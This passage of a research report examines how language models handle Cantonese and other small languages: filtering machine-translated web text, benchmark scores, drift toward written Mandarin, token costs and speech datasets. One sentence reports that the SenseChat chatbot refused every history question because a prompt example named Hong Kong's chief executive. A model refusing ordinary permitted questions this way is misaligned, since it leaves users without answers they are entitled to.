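A cleaner test is to train the same model twice, with and without the suspect text. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) did this with non-English Wikipedias. Removing text in the wrong script and duplicate or near-duplicate articles cut 29% of articles and 12% of characters. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its articles, many of which contained only the word for "reference". The team then trained small models in 50 languages on the raw and the filtered text and had them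 sort passages by topic.

Most scores changed by less than five points in either direction. Cebuano, whose Wikipedia was written almost entirely by bots, improved by 12%. Acehnese dropped by 12 points, apparently because its edition was so small that removing half of it did more harm than the repetition had. When the team instead adapted a model already trained on other languages, filtering raised the Acehnese score by 8 points. Earlier experiments cited in *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) also suggest that filtering can help, since models trained on bot-made or template-translated articles did worse than those trained on human-written ones.

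So bad text does some damage, but in these tests most of it was closer to useless than harmful. Topic sorting is an easy test, because a model can recognise an article about football even in terrible Acehnese. It would not detect the kind of loss that Katz and colleagues found in Yiddish.

None of these studies traced an error from a bad page into a model and back out onto new pages. The published evidence shows that people post machine translations in languages they can't read, and that crawlers collect them in quantity. It suggests that models then write worse. It is still an inference that each generation of models makes the next one worse, as the word "spiral" implies. Translation programs have also been improving for other reasons, and a better program would add fewer errors to the text that later models learn from.

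### How much a filter can remove

One reply to the spiral argument is that developers can clean their data. Suppose, as an invented example, that a language starts with 1 million words online, all written by people. Over the next five years, people add 100,000 words a year and machines add 400,000. The language then has 1.5 million human words and 2 million machine words online, so machines have written 57% of the text.

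If a filter removes 90% of the machine text but also, by mistake, 20% of the human text, the machine share falls to 14%. The filter also deletes 300,000 human words, or three years of the community's writing.

Real filters for small languages are not this good. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) tested detectors on human and machine translations into Swahili, among other languages. They asked general models from 2025 to judge single sentences without special training, and they trained dedicated detectors to judge longer passages. The better of these detectors averaged 75% accuracy across human and machine translations. The table applies these results to the invented language, assuming the trained detector is equally accurate on both.

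| Filter | Machine text removed | Human text lost | Human words left | Machine words left | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1,500,000 | 2,000,000 | 57% |
| Invented filter | 90% | 20% | 1,200,000 | 200,000 | 14% |
| Trained detector | 75% | 25% | 1,125,000 | 500,000 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27% | 23% | 1,155,000 | 1,460,000 | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 14% | 25% | 1,125,000 | 1,720,000 | 60% |

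A filter helps only if it removes a larger proportion of the machine text than of the human text. GPT-5 removed a larger proportion of the human text, so using it would leave a smaller corpus with a slightly higher share of machine text. Newer models may do better. The trained detector's result probably overstates its accuracy, because the Swahili test used only translation programs that the detector had seen in training. In English and Spanish, detection rates fell by roughly ten points on unfamiliar programs. Some detectors also missed good translations more often than poor ones, but this is less worrying because good translations presumably do less harm.

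Judging whole sources is often easier than judging sentences. Once Šuppa and colleagues had identified the web addresses behind the Slovak content farm, they could find all of its pages with a simple test. Running their full set of tests over 26.5 million documents took 0.7 seconds. To find text labelled as the wrong language, *FineWeb2* used lists of telltale words, much as the Cantonese detectors do. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents contained none of the expected words, and in the worst corpora over 90% of the text was actually in a larger related language. Filtering by these lists raised accuracy by almost 30% for some languages.

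Such methods still miss badly written text in roughly the right language. Tatariya and colleagues ranked Wikipedias in four tiers by how much their filters removed. Inari Saami, Scots and Greenlandic were in the top tier, and Cantonese was in the second. The filters removed little from the Scots Wikipedia because its articles were in the right alphabet and were not copies of one another. Greenlandic was in the top tier probably because Wehr had already deleted the worst of it.

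That leaves choosing the sources by hand, as Katz and colleagues did for Yiddish. Their corpus came from nine sources they trusted, including news sites, two discussion forums and a library of more than 12,000 scanned books. The books supplied 723 million of its 915 million words. They could leave out most of the web because Yiddish writers had produced so many books before it existed, but few small languages have a library that size.

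## How well do current models handle Cantonese and other small languages?

The strongest models understand written Cantonese well, despite having had little of it to learn from. By 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could translate difficult Cantonese sentences almost as accurately as a professional. But it got 11 of 25 simple questions wrong when asked which characters sound alike. Both results come from *HKCanto-Eval* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the broadest benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for Cantonese.

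### What HKCanto-Eval asks

| Part | Size | Sample task |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 14,042 questions, in English and Cantonese | A multiple-choice question on a school or university subject, such as abstract algebra |
| Hong Kong exams | 1,662 questions | Choose the shortest taxi route between two landmarks |
| Local culture | 277 questions | Where do the Demae Itcho noodles sold in Hong Kong come from? |
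| Pronunciation | 100 questions | Which of 二, 逸, 醫 and 倚 sounds the same as 一 ("one")? (None of them) |
| Characters | About 100 questions | Which character completes a sentence meaning "I'm too ... to eat any more"? (飽, "full") |
| Transcription | 150 sentences | Spell out a sentence in Jyutping |
| Everyday language tasks | 20 sentences, 20 longer texts, and 1,599 reviews and comments | Translate a complaint about a job that leaves the speaker half dead |

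The exam questions are in standard written Chinese, with an English version where one exists, so they test knowledge of Hong Kong more than knowledge of Cantonese. In the pronunciation example, a model that relies on Mandarin will wrongly choose 醫 ("doctor"), because 一 and 醫 are both *yī* in Mandarin. In Cantonese they are *jat1* and *ji1*.

The team tested 23 models. The table gives results for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

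| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2 72B | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, in English | 84.8% | 85.0% | 82.9% | 25.0% (guessing) |
| General knowledge, in Cantonese | 80.3% | 81.5% | 78.3% | 25.5% (guessing) |
| Hong Kong exams, in Chinese | 75.3% | 75.2% | 76.3% | 24.6% (guessing) |
| Local culture | 77.2% | 75.0% | 77.7% | 75.6% (people) |
| Translation | 98.3% | 91.9% | 96.6% | 99.1% (human translations) |
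| Characters that rhyme | 96.0% | 64.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% (guessing) |
| Characters that sound the same | 56.0% | 28.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% (guessing) |

The 23 models scored an average of 7.5 points lower on the general-knowledge questions in Cantonese than in English, but these three scored only 3.5 to 4.6 points lower. Some of the drop may come from mistakes in the Cantonese version, which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash translated.

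On local culture, the best models slightly beat the human average, but results vary widely by topic. People got only 53.0% on a quiz about Hong Kong's geography, while GPT-4o got 67.9%. On slang and expressions, people got 85.8% and the best model got 79.6%. The volunteers had an advantage here, because the team dropped questions that fewer than 40% of them could answer. Even so, some of the models' gaps are large. On the question about the noodles, 94% of people answered correctly, but only two of the 23 models did. Cheng and colleagues suspect that good scores on culture mostly reflect the amount of Wikipedia content about Hong Kong.

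Political filters can also affect results. SenseChat, a Cantonese chatbot from the Chinese company SenseTime, refused to answer any questions in the history section because one of the worked examples in the prompt named Hong Kong's chief executive.

Pronunciation was the clearest weakness. Most models did little better than guessing on questions about characters that sound the same, although there were only 25 of these, so each counts for four percentage points. In the transcription task, GPT-4o's error rate was 5.4%, close to the 5.0% of a conventional rule-based program. Qwen2 72B's error rate was 74.0%, even though it matched GPT-4o on culture and exams.

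This pattern makes sense for a model that learns from text. Chinese characters are an unreliable guide to pronunciation, and Cantonese writing seldom comes with Jyutping. A model can be trained on thousands of examples of 行 without learning that it is pronounced *haang4* when it means "to walk" and *hong4* in the word for "bank". Pronunciation matters a great deal for explaining a pun, writing song lyrics or teaching a child to read aloud, though little for summarising a report.

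### Scores for a newer model

In their 2026 report on CantoneseLLM v2, Cheng and colleagues tested two unmodified Qwen3 models from Alibaba on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions. The larger one, Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking, writes a reasoning trace before it answers.

| Part of HKCanto-Eval | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, in English | 81.08 | 86.65 |
| General knowledge, in Cantonese | 76.68 | 82.52 |
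| Academic and professional exams | 81.61 | 86.70 |
| Local culture | 57.94 | 68.65 |
| Linguistic questions | 39.50 | 57.00 |
| Average | 67.36 | 76.30 |

The larger Qwen3 scored about ten points higher on the exams than any 2024 model had in Chinese, but nine points lower on culture than Qwen2 72B, which has more than twice as many parameters. This is probably because working through a problem helps with an accounting question but can't supply a fact about noodles that the model never learned. Smaller models generally store fewer such facts.

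Progress on linguistic questions is less evident. Excluding the transcription task, GPT-4o averaged about 58% on that part of the benchmark in the earlier test, almost the same as Qwen3's 57%. This compares a leading commercial model with one small enough for many organisations to run themselves, so newer commercial models may have moved further ahead.

### Facts that appear only in Cantonese

A model may fail a question in Cantonese because it can't read the language or because it doesn't know the answer. Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*. They compared the introductions of matching articles in the Cantonese and Mandarin Wikipedias and wrote 294 questions about facts that appeared only in the Cantonese introductions. They then asked six open-weight models these questions in Mandarin.

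Without help, the models answered between 8% and 20% of the questions correctly. When the prompt included the Cantonese introduction, they answered between 69% and 89% correctly. Translating that introduction into Mandarin first made five of the six models slightly less accurate. So the models could read Cantonese well but lacked the information they needed to answer without the introduction.

The low scores don't prove that models neglect Cantonese sources in particular. The team chose facts that were missing from the Mandarin introductions, so many were probably obscure, and it had no matching set of facts found only in Mandarin. Still, a Hong Kong library or government department could get much better answers from an ordinary model by supplying it with the relevant Cantonese documents, and might not need to train its own.

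The missing facts were not all local. Only 36% of the Cantonese articles were about places or subjects in the Cantonese-speaking region. The rest included articles on Japanese footballers and the Doppler effect.

### How far Mandarin carries a model

Some of the models' skill in Cantonese must come from Mandarin, which shares Cantonese's script and much of its formal vocabulary. *CantoNLU*, the benchmark by Min and colleagues, measures how much by testing three small models of an older type called BERT, which label and compare text but don't hold conversations. One was trained only on Mandarin, one on Mandarin and then Cantonese, and one only on Cantonese.

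The seven tasks include choosing the more natural of two sentences, judging whether a restaurant review is positive, and working out which word depends on which in a sentence. The Mandarin model averaged 67.5, the best adapted model 69.4 and the Cantonese-only model 65.1. Training on Mandarin alone brought a model within two points of the best adapted model, and was a better starting point than training on the 700 million characters of Cantonese available for the Cantonese-only model.

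The models' strengths varied by task, which the averages don't show. On words with several meanings, the adapted model scored 92.7 and the Mandarin model 78.9. The Cantonese-only model was weakest there, at 70.6, but it did best on grammar, scoring 78.2 at identifying parts of speech, compared with 74.6 for the Mandarin model. Models seem to learn some sentence structure from even a small amount of real Cantonese that they don't learn from a large amount of Mandarin. No model was good at linking words to one another, and the best score was about 32.

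Turkish has about as many speakers as Cantonese but far more text online. *Evaluating Modern Large Language Models on Low-Resource and Morphologically Rich Languages* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 100 factual questions in each of three languages, including Cantonese and Turkish.

| Model | Turkish | Japanese | Cantonese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 82% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 75% | 60% |
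| Mistral 7B | 55% | 50% | 30% |

The gap between Turkish and Cantonese scores grew from 7 points for GPT-4o to 18 for Llama and 25 for Mistral. The questions differed between languages, so any one model's gap could mean only that the Cantonese set was harder, but all the models answered the same sets, so their gaps can be compared. Native speakers' ratings of the models' writing showed a similar pattern. On a five-point scale for fluency, GPT-4o scored 4.8 in Turkish and 4.6 in Cantonese, while Mistral scored 3.2 and 2.3. People who rely on small, free models therefore get a much worse service in Cantonese than those who can pay for the best models.

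### The same problems in English and Cantonese

The CantoneseLLM v2 report shows a much larger gap. Partway through training, Cheng and colleagues measured how difficult their practice problems were by having their model try each one eight times (four times for programming) and recording how often it succeeded. Four of the problem types paired English originals with machine translations into Cantonese.

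| Problem type | Solved in English | Solved in Cantonese | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 63.1% | 38.4% | 24.7 points |
| Workplace assistant tasks | 45.1% | 26.2% | 18.9 points |
| Programming | 31.3% | 20.8% | 10.5 points |
| Multiple-choice science | 49.1% | 43.1% | 6.0 points |

These figures come from a partly trained version of the team's own 30B model, built from Qwen3, that was not meant for use. It had completed the first of two rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Earlier fine-tuning had damaged its ability to reason, and the first round of rewards had then trained it to write its working in the language of the question. The mathematics gap therefore reflects the difficulty of both reading a translated problem and solving it in Cantonese, a language in which its training had included few worked examples.

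Unmodified Qwen3 scored only 4.1 points lower in Cantonese than in English on general knowledge, where it didn't have to reason in Cantonese. This gap isn't strictly comparable with the 25-point one because the tests covered different subjects. Even so, someone who asks an ordinary model a question in Cantonese shouldn't expect a 25-point drop. That figure is more relevant to developers who want a model to reason in Cantonese so that Cantonese speakers can follow its reasoning.

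Poor translation can also exaggerate such gaps, because a model may get a badly translated question wrong when it could have answered a well-written version. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Handle Cantonese?*, introduced another benchmark, covering facts, mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) cites their work for a difference of around 20% between Cantonese and English. But the HKCanto-Eval team had criticised an earlier version of the benchmark for its machine translations. One gave a three-year-old's age with 年, the word for calendar years, where Cantonese requires 歲.

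### Paying more for the same sentence

Companies usually charge for models by the token, and a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. A language that needs more tokens for the same sentence therefore costs more to use and leaves less room for long documents. Token counts differ because the program that splits text into tokens builds its vocabulary from sequences that are common in its own training text. It gives frequent words in well-represented languages a token each and splits other words into pieces.

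The earlier sentence "He is eating at home now" has nine characters in both written Cantonese and standard written Chinese. Suppose the program has single tokens for the standard words 現在 ("now"), 正在 (which marks an action in progress), 家裏 ("home") and 吃飯 ("eat a meal"), but no Cantonese token longer than one character. The standard sentence would then take five tokens and the Cantonese one nine, or 80% more. If the program also lacked a token for 喺 ("at"), it might have to store that character as three separate bytes, for a total of eleven tokens.

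Real vocabularies vary widely. The Mandarin model that Min and colleagues tested has about 8,000 Chinese tokens, each a single character, so it would need nine tokens for either sentence. The vocabulary they built from Cantonese text has about 32,000 tokens, 27,000 of them longer than one character. A developer can therefore reduce the number of extra tokens Cantonese needs, but changing an existing model's vocabulary means training it on the new tokens.

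### Are the tests nearly saturated?

When introducing their own models, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the argument that Cantonese may no longer need them. The largest models now have "near-saturated" scores on many tests for particular languages and countries, meaning that they get almost everything right.

Current models can plausibly handle reading and exam questions in Cantonese well. GPT-4o was already within a point of the human translations in 2024, and two of Google's models got perfect scores on a Hong Kong school-leaving exam in Chinese listening. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, models averaged 66.6% in English and 64.0% in Chinese, though Claude Opus 4.6 scored six points higher in Chinese than in English. GPT-5.4 got 70.7% on the same test and GPT-4o only 39.7%, so today's best models probably beat the 2024 results for Cantonese too. Neither of the HKCanto-Eval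 reports includes the strongest commercial models of 2026.

The case is much weaker for local knowledge and pronunciation, where Qwen3 still had plenty of room to improve. It is also unclear how far success in other languages carries over to Cantonese. One of the two benchmarks the team cites as evidence of saturation is about France, and French has abundant text. Some multilingual tests also remain hard for recent models. On *M-GATE* (2026), which covers grammar and translation, Claude Opus 4.7's individual scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.88.

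### Languages with much less data

Models can draw on Mandarin to handle Cantonese, but many languages have no large relative that shares their script. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested models in twelve languages, four of them African. GPT-5 scored 73.4 in English, 51.6 in Swahili, 48.4 in Wolof, 45.9 in Yoruba and 45.4 in Zulu, which is 28 points below its English score.

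Scarce data is unlikely to explain the whole difference. GPT-5 also scored only 57.7 in French and 56.7 in German, which have plenty of text. The older and smaller GPT-4o mini averaged 60.0 across the twelve languages, higher than GPT-5's 58.2. Something other than knowledge of the languages must have affected the results, perhaps the way the test prompted the models or processed their answers. GPT-5 still scored lowest in the four African languages, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

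Models may still read a language poorly when it is closely related to a widely used one. Pei and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia test with Bavarian and German. When given the Bavarian passage that contained the answer, the models answered between 60% and 81% of the questions correctly, lower than their scores with Cantonese. Bavarian has no standard spelling, and its Wikipedia has 27,000 pages, compared with 146,000 in the Cantonese edition.

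Results for some very small languages are more encouraging. About 400,000 people in the north of the Netherlands speak West Frisian. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 correct automatic transcripts of West Frisian speech, which cut the word error rate from 21.1% to 13.8%. The sentences came from a storybook with no electronic edition and from a native speaker who wrote new ones, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

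### What the tests miss

Most languages have few test results of any kind. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 recent multilingual benchmarks, which contained 242 datasets and covered 219 languages. It reports that 36% of the languages appeared in only one dataset, but it also gives the number as 48, which would be 22%. On either figure, there are dozens of languages for which any claim of model support rests on a single test.

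The tests are also narrow. Researchers have tested the ten best-resourced languages on a median of 14 kinds of task, but most low-resource languages on only one to three, often translation or sorting text by topic or mood. Very few datasets check whether a model gives dangerous answers in a small language. Cantonese is better covered, since *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* tested two models in Cantonese and rated their handling of private information, sensitive information and intellectual property as reasonably good.

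Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each language in each test dataset separately and found that 56% of entries were translated from English, 36% were original, and the rest were partly adapted. A translated test can show whether a model understands a question about American law in Yoruba, but not whether it knows what Yoruba speakers would ask. Native tests measure this better, but they usually cover few languages because local experts have to write them.

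Test questions can also leak into training data. Researchers checked for this by rewording questions in nine ways and seeing whether models did suspiciously better on the original wording. They found signs of leakage in 67.9% of model-language combinations for one older dataset, but in 2% or fewer for several recent ones. Leaks do the most damage when a language has only one test. Model developers seldom help outsiders judge the risk. Of 23 recent releases, 87% came with no analysis of leaked test data, and 35% reported no multilingual results.

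Even a clean, native multiple-choice test shows only that a model can pick an answer. HKCanto-Eval's summarising task, which people marked, ranked the models very differently. Llama 3.1 405B scored 78.4% on general knowledge in Cantonese but 8.0% on summarising Cantonese texts, while Gemma 2 9B, a far smaller model, scored 64.3% and 91.3%. Some of the low marks reflect trouble with long inputs or failing to finish the task, but those failures still matter to a user who wants a summary.

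A test that marks only the final answer can also miss poor Cantonese. Cheng and colleagues gave four models a translated arithmetic problem about selling eggs, and all four reached the right answer, 18 dollars. But two wrote their working in simplified Chinese, where 只 stands for both the Cantonese word for "only" and 隻, the word used for counting eggs.

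## Why do models drift from Cantonese toward written Mandarin?

A model can start a sentence in Cantonese and finish it in standard written Chinese, and any Hong Kong reader will still understand it. The two share most of their characters and much of their formal vocabulary, so it is often hard to tell where a text switches.

### How a sentence slips

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the standard word 在 ("at") is a thousand times as common in the training text as the Cantonese 喺. Without any context, the odds of 喺 are 1 to 1,000. If the sentence contains 佢 ("he") and 而家 ("now"), which are so typical of Cantonese that they raise those odds 50,000-fold, the odds become 50 to 1 in favour of 喺. That still leaves 在 with a chance of about 2%. Training pushes a real model's probabilities in the same direction, though the model doesn't do this multiplication as a separate step.

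Suppose a model has a 2% chance of using the Mandarin word each time it must choose between a Cantonese word and its Mandarin equivalent. If each choice were independent, a short reply with ten such choices would contain at least one Mandarin word 18% of the time, and a longer one with 200 choices would do so 98% of the time. In practice the choices affect one another, because the model chooses each word based on what it has already written. Writing the Mandarin 在 instead of the Cantonese 喺 makes the passage look less Cantonese, so another Mandarin word becomes more likely.

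Pre-training does not penalize a model for mixing Cantonese with standard Chinese. People in Hong Kong often switch between the two on social media, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so the training text contains many real examples of this mixing.

Researchers call unintended switching between languages "language confusion", and *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) notes that it is more common in low-resource languages. In *Language Confusion Gate* (2025), Zhang, Huang and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team examined cases where Qwen3 8B had a wrong-language token among its likely next choices. A wrong-language token ranked first in 56.74% of these cases, but a token in the right language was in the top three in 99.29% of them.

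Part of the reason is how a model scores tokens. It represents both the context and each token as vectors, or lists of numbers, and calculates:

score = length of context vector × length of token vector × cosine of the angle between them

The cosine measures how well the token fits the context. When two tokens fit equally well, the one with the longer vector gets the higher score. In Qwen3 8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens were among the longest 5% of vectors, compared with 0.14% of tokens from low-resource languages. The same bias could favour 在 over 喺, but the study doesn't show whether it does, because it sorts tokens by script and puts Cantonese and Mandarin in the same class. It found stray Chinese or Japanese characters in only 0.57% of GPT-5-Chat's replies, but sorting by script would not detect a switch from Cantonese to Mandarin.

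Human readers find far more drift. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a government test in which a native speaker classified two open-weight models' replies to about 150 Cantonese prompts.

| Language of the reply | One model | The other |
|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 3% |
| Mandarin | 42% | 43% |
| Cantonese mixed with Mandarin | 7% | 42% |

Mistral Large and Gemma 2 rarely replied entirely in Cantonese. Cantonese was not on either model's list of supported languages, and the best current models probably do much better.

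### Four kinds of drift

| What drifts | Hong Kong Cantonese | Drifted version | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 而家 | 現在 | now |
| Grammar | 我高過你 | 我比你高 | I am taller than you |
| Script | 三隻 | 三只 | three (of an animal, egg and so on) |
| Region | 的士 | 計程車 (Taiwan) | taxi |

When Cheng and colleagues tested an intermediate version of their larger model on the problem about selling eggs, it began its working in Cantonese but later wrote 現在 for "now". It also used the standard construction 在...中 ("in ..."), both parts of which differ from the usual Cantonese 喺...入面. These slips came in reminders about which language to use. One reminder, 在回應中，要用口語廣東話 ("In the response, colloquial Cantonese should be used"), is mostly standard written Chinese.

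Grammar is harder to check than vocabulary because every word may be acceptable in Cantonese even when the sentence follows Mandarin grammar. *Low-Resource NMT* (2025), a study of translation between Hong Kong's written and spoken languages, gives the example of 多 ("more"), which goes before the verb in standard Chinese and after it in Cantonese.

Script drift can lose information. Software can automatically convert 隻, the measure word for eggs and many animals, to the simplified 只. But 只 could convert back to either 隻 (*zek3*) or 只 (*zi2*, "only"), depending on which the writer meant.

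A model can drift toward another region's vocabulary even when it uses the correct script. The Taiwanese word for taxi, 計程車, is written in Traditional characters, but Hong Kong uses 的士. Much of the Traditional Chinese text on the web is Taiwanese, so models are likely to default to Taiwanese usage, though this report has no measurement of how often they do. Names caused a related problem in the government test. When a prompt used the Cantonese form of a name, the models sometimes failed to identify the person or thing and gave an irrelevant answer.

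Common checks catch only some of this drift. To choose a translation model for *SiniticMTError* (2025), a collection of translation errors in Chinese languages, researchers looked for Traditional characters and characters specific to Cantonese. A sentence with Mandarin word order and Taiwanese vocabulary could still pass.

### Why the working stays in standard Chinese

The two models that worked through the egg problem in simplified Chinese had been told to use Hong Kong Cantonese, and they largely did so in their answers. Developers use worked examples to teach models to reason, then reward them for correct answers. The examples are mostly in languages such as English and standard Chinese, and Cheng and colleagues could not find a large collection of native Cantonese ones. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training does not penalize a model for working in whichever language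 most reliably produces a correct one.

Changing this can make a model perform worse. Zhang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that mixed languages during training. When its developers added a reward for keeping to one language, its performance fell measurably.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3's base models on their corpus of Cantonese, Hong Kong and English text. They then subtracted the parameters of Alibaba's original base model from those of its finished chat model and added the difference to their own. This let their models follow instructions without further training, but it also carried over the language the chat model reasoned in, and the 8B model still reasoned in simplified Chinese. So adding Cantonese text to a model's training data does little to change the language in which it reasons. The team later had to reward reasoning in Cantonese directly.

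The evidence on Alibaba's own 30B model is less clear. The published opening of its reasoning on the egg problem contains plainly Cantonese words, such as 佢 ("he" or "she") and 朝早 ("morning"), but elsewhere the same report describes the model's reasoning as mostly standard written Chinese.

Most Hong Kong readers can follow a model's working in standard written Chinese, so the immediate harm is small. But the same drift can appear in the answer. Alibaba's 8B model wrote 16只 and 9只 when giving numbers of eggs, then correctly used 隻 in the next sentence. Someone reading the answer aloud in Hong Kong would have to correct the first two instances.

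*Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025), an Arabic study, shows that a test that checks only the answer can miss large differences in how well models use a dialect. Native speakers gave one general Arabic model 90% for completing its tasks but only 29% for correct Saudi dialect. A model fine-tuned on the dialect scored 92% and 69%.

Exact-match scoring can mark a correct answer wrong because it is in the wrong script. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) added an irrelevant Hindi sentence to English questions, and Llama 3.1 8B often switched script. Of 148 replies that switched script on questions the model had previously answered correctly, 120 were still correct, but the scoring program had marked them wrong. A useful test of Cantonese therefore needs to score the answer, the language of the answer and the language of the working separately.

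### Dictation, translation, keyboards and voices

Dictation software learns from recordings paired with text, and text labelled "Cantonese" may contain no written Cantonese. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (Lau, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checked two widely used collections. The lead author, Mingfei Lau of Google, has worked with the linguist Chaak-ming Lau on detecting Cantonese text.

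| Collection and label | Standard written Chinese | Cantonese | Mixed or no clear markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, "Cantonese (Hong Kong)" | 89.8% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Common Voice, "Chinese (Hong Kong)" | 9.6% | 40.3% | 50.1% |
| Common Voice, "Cantonese" | 0.1% | 75.7% | 24.3% |

To make FLEURS, professional translators translated sentences from English Wikipedia into each language, and speakers read the translations aloud. For Cantonese, the translators probably used standard written Chinese, as Hong Kong writers normally do for encyclopaedic text. A program trained on the recordings will learn 他們 (*taa1 mun4*, "they") as read from a page, but not 佢哋 (*keoi5 dei6*), which people actually say. Film subtitles can cause a different problem, because if the actor says 佢哋 and the subtitle has 他們, the program learns to translate as it transcribes.

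Such data also distort the scores. Suppose someone says the earlier sentence 佢而家喺屋企食緊飯 ("He is eating at home now") and the program transcribes it perfectly. If the answer key has the standard version, 他現在正在家裏吃飯, eight of the nine characters count as errors, an error rate of 89%. A developer trying to lower that figure would make the program worse at writing Cantonese.

The same problem affects *WenetSpeech-Yue*, a newer, large Cantonese speech corpus. Its processing pipeline converts transcripts from traditional to simplified characters and uses a small Qwen model to correct them. Developers who want Hong Kong spelling must convert the text back, which again requires distinguishing 只 from 隻. None of these studies tested a commercial dictation product, so they explain how dictation could come to standardise Cantonese speech, but not how common this is.

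A predictive keyboard works on the same principle as a language model, and could favour 現在 over 而家 for the same reasons. Accepting a suggestion takes one tap, whereas typing a different word takes several. This could plausibly push people toward written Mandarin, but the size of the effect is unknown. In a feature by the journalist Zhang, *Why ChatGPT struggles with Cantonese like a Mandarin speaker*, a Cantonese speaker from Guangzhou estimated that he didn't know how to write roughly 30% of Cantonese words. People who don't know how to write a word often type something that sounds similar on a pinyin keyboard.

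The government test's Cantonese team prepared its prompts with Microsoft's Bing Translator, but the output needed extensive correction because it often contained Mandarin and simplified characters. Translation systems also have trouble translating from Cantonese. *Next-Level Cantonese-to-Mandarin Translation* (Dai, Chan and colleagues, 2025) scored commercial systems by how closely their wording matched human translations. Microsoft's system scored 83.8 on history and 40.8 on conversation. Much of this gap is probably because formal Cantonese is already close to Mandarin, so a system can leave much of a history sentence unchanged. In conversation, it must handle particles and word order that differ between the two.

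Synthetic voices can speak Cantonese with a Mandarin accent. Cantonese has six tones and Mandarin four, and a voice trained mainly on Mandarin can carry Mandarin patterns into Cantonese. In 2025, Annie Lab's *Misleading* fact-checked a viral video featuring a voice that made conspicuous tone errors and mixed in some Mandarin. It identified the voice as Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. When the fact-checkers tested Doubao themselves, it spoke mostly Mandarin.

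Zhang's feature describes a similar accent in ChatGPT's voice in 2023 and 2024. That system wrote a reply as text and then read it aloud, including any Mandarin wording the text contained. But Tan Lee, a speech engineer at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told Zhang that the poor accent had commercial causes. Lee said the university's best synthetic Cantonese was already hard to tell from a human voice, and that companies could buy the data they needed. If so, companies could fix the accent much sooner than the shortage of written Cantonese.

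### The same drift in Arabic

Arabic speakers use a local dialect in conversation and Modern Standard Arabic in most formal writing. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (Elozeiri, Abassy et al., 2026) tested two Arabic models on prompts written in dialect, with and without an explicit request to reply in that dialect. Each score below is the probability that a reply is in dialect multiplied by the probability that it is in the right dialect, so the maximum is 1.

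| Dialect | ALLaM, no request | ALLaM, with request | Fanar, no request | Fanar, with request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 0.306 | 0.631 | 0.018 | 0.383 |
| Moroccan | 0.168 | 0.518 | 0.025 | 0.345 |
| Syrian | 0.094 | 0.260 | 0.006 | 0.158 |
| Saudi | 0.036 | 0.194 | 0.004 | 0.028 |

Both models could write much more dialect than they did by default. The team also compared each model's internal activity on matching dialect and standard sentences, then added the average difference to that activity as the model wrote. This made the output more dialectal, even when the prompt was in standard Arabic. With ALLaM, changing only the first 10 to 20 tokens was nearly as effective as changing more, because the model then continued in dialect by itself. This supports the idea that the opening of a reply strongly affects what follows. Fanar needed the change for longer, and human raters found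 its Moroccan Arabic more authentic but less fluent.

The strongest models do better when given a clear instruction. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) tested models by having them translate conversations from standard Arabic into 13 national dialects. A program scored the translations from 0 (fully standard) to 1 (highly dialectal). Human translations and GPT-5's both averaged 0.61. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.67, while Qwen3 8B, a small model, scored 0.10.

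Models can produce text that sounds dialectal more easily than they can produce the right dialect. When GPT-5 and Gemini were asked to continue conversations in a particular country's Arabic dialect, an automatic identifier matched only 45% and 51% of their replies to that dialect. The identifier makes mistakes, so the true rates may be higher. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) also found that naming a dialect made it more common in the output, and that different models defaulted to different dialects.

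### Formal writing or forced standardisation?

Hong Kong users often want standard written Chinese, even when they make the request in Cantonese. Someone might type 幫我寫封信畀業主 ("Help me write a letter to my landlord") and expect a letter in standard written Chinese. If the same person then asks for a message to a friend, Cantonese is the natural choice. If they ask for the landlord's letter in Cantonese, they should get that too. A model that writes all three in standard Chinese is imposing that form on the user.

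*OLA* (2026), a study of conversations that mix languages, distinguishes between a model disobeying an explicit instruction about language and a model misjudging what the user expects when there is no instruction. The first is easy to test, but to test the second, researchers need to know what people in Hong Kong would write in the same situation, including how much they would mix Cantonese and written Mandarin. Researchers should also check the script and regional vocabulary. A Hong Kong writer who chooses the formal register still uses Traditional characters and local terms, so formality doesn't explain why a model would suddenly write 计程车, or 只 instead of 隻.

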